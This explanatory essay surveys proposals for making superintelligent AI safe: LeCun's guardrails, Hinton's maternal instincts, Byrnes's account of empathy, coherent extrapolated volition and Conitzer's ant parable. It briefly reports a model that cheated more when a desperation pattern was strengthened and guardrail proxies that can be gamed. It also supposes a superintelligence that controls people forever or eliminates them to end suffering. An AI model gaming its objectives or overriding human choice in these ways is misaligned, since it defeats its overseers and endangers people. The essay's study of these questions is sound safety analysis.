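Yann LeCun calls his proposal "objective-driven AI". In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he describes a machine that predicts the results of possible actions, scores how bad each result would be and carries out the plan with the lowest score. Engineers would build in some of the scoring rules permanently as guardrails. The machine could choose only plans that served the objective people gave it and respected these guardrails.

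For example, a robot chopping carrots in a kitchen might get a penalty of 1 for each minute of delay and 1,000 for moving the knife within a metre of a person. If a child runs in, waiting two minutes adds a penalty of 2 and carrying on adds 1,000, so the robot waits without needing to fear hurting the child.

In August 2025, LeCun said he considered submission to humans and empathy the two most important guardrails. Nobody knows how to write either as a quantity for the machine to minimize, whereas distance from a knife is easy to measure. A rough substitute could be as easy to cheat as a count of recorded sales, and Byrnes argued in 2023 that LeCun had not solved this problem.

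LeCun answers that engineers would improve the guardrails gradually, as they did with jet engine safety. That works if early failures are small enough to survive, as they usually would be for kitchen robots.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, a 2025 system that LeCun helped develop, tests part of the idea. After training on more than a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could move objects with a robot arm by predicting which movements would bring the scene closer to a picture of the goal. This is good evidence that such planning can work for simple tasks, but the experiments didn't test any guardrail resembling empathy.

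### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, a co-winner of the 2018 Turing Award, thinks people are unlikely to stay in control of a superintelligent AI by being stronger than it. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. He said the only good example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother.

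This kind of care, unlike a guardrail, could last even if the machine became much more powerful. Hinton thought most superintelligent AIs with maternal instincts would choose to keep them, and Bostrom similarly expected a machine that cared about people to go on caring.

Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, speaking at the same conference, disagreed with the approach and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her objection would apply even if the instincts worked. A good mother gives her children more freedom as they grow up, but a superintelligence might never consider people grown up, and could keep them safe forever by deciding everything for them.

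### Would emotion be a safeguard?

Byrnes has tried to work out what human kindness consists of, so that programmers could build something similar. In two essays from November 2025, he describes two innate sources of reward. One makes it pleasant to see a friend happy and unpleasant to see a friend suffer. The other makes it pleasant to believe that people one admires approve of what one is doing.

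In his account, the first works by partly reproducing another person's feelings. When Anna notices that her friend Ben is in pain, thinking about his pain briefly sets off some of the same reactions in her brain as her own pain would. Older parts of her brain treat this signal as bad because Ben is a friend. If they classed him as an enemy, the same signal could feel good.

Emotion of this kind could make a machine safer by making people's suffering matter to it directly, so it would not need to gain anything from being kind. A feeling like alarm could also interrupt a plan when someone got hurt, before the machine calculated whether to continue. But emotion can also make a machine less safe. Anthropic found that strengthening a model's pattern for desperation made it cheat more.

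Human care is also partial. A father who loves his daughter may sign deportation orders at work and eat pork from factory farms. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found in 2010 that men who inhaled oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding and childbirth, behaved more generously towards members of their own group, but not towards outsiders. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has described how even mothers, in many societies, abandoned newborns when they had too little food or help.

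Byrnes thinks the same drives can produce some of this cruelty. Someone who finds another person's pain unpleasant can feel better by helping, or by no longer thinking of that person as someone who matters. The desire for approval encourages honesty in some groups and persecution in others. A machine with an exact copy of human drives might therefore treat us roughly the way we treat one another or the way we treat pigs.

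Engineers could try to leave out the worst parts, such as the response to enemies, and make the machine's concern cover everyone. But they wouldn't know how the drives interact, so a change that looked harmless could have surprising effects. For example, a machine that found suffering unbearable might decide that the surest way to prevent it was to have no people. The machine's concern would protect people only if it included respect for their wish to go on living and make their own choices.

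Intelligent people can care about others, and some continue to do so even when they have a lot of power. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that such concern would survive in a machine millions of times more powerful than its creators.

### What a benevolent superintelligence could do

The benefits of success would be enormous. In the 2003 paper that introduced the paperclip machine, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could help eliminate disease, poverty and environmental destruction. About 62 million people die every year, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. A machine with no rivals could also stop arms races and enforce agreements that countries now break because they don't trust one another.

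If a superintelligence could prevent deaths, delaying it would mean that more people die. But with 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of risk that it kills everyone amounts to 82 million expected deaths, or about 16 months of deaths at the current rate. So even if the machine would end all death at once, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by one percentage point. This counts only people alive today. Including future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, while a high chance of some other catastrophe in the meantime would weaken it.

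People would also have to decide what the machine should aim for. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that it aim for humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, as far as those wishes agreed. This avoids committing the machine to one generation's values. For example, a machine that served the values of most governments in 1800 would have protected slavery.

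But nobody knows how far people's improved wishes would agree, or how to check whether a machine had worked them out correctly. People might still want control over their own future. A benevolent machine would then have to let them make some mistakes that it could easily prevent.

### Humans who serve ants

Even a machine that wanted to help might not get useful instructions. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve their interests. He tells the story through seven short memoirs by humans who serve the ants in different ways.

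In the first, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They do their jobs well but never study disease, so when the ants start dying they don't know what to do. In the second, humans have more freedom and try to get as much satisfaction as possible from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside ant colonies to spear them. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm.

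Other memoirs restrict the humans more carefully. In the fourth, which Conitzer compares to Scientist AI, humans may only give the ants information. They can explain where food is but not what an infection is, and a fungus kills the ants. In the fifth, humans may take only actions that ants could recognise. They lead sick ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug.

People would do better than ants in both cases. Most patients can take an antibiotic correctly without understanding how it works, and an AI that only answered questions could tell doctors how to make a new one. People also have general concepts, such as health and consent, that cover things they haven't imagined. They could forbid a machine to endanger them for its own satisfaction even if they had never heard of an anteater farm. The machine might still find an option that their concepts didn't clearly cover.

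In the seventh memoir, which is harder to answer, humans have set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans do. It concludes that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer connects this to machines like Russell's, which learn what people want by observing them. He doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant.

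Conitzer acknowledges that the gap between people and AI may never be this large. With language, culture and some help from AI, people might learn to understand whatever a superintelligence could explain. He finds this more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already close to a limit, but sees little reason to be confident in it. He points out that people still struggle to understand quantum theory intuitively, a century after physicists developed it.

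He suggests that doing the job really well might require solving every problem in philosophy, including whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them and not need people's concepts to work out what is good. But Conitzer asks whether we would accept the result if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.
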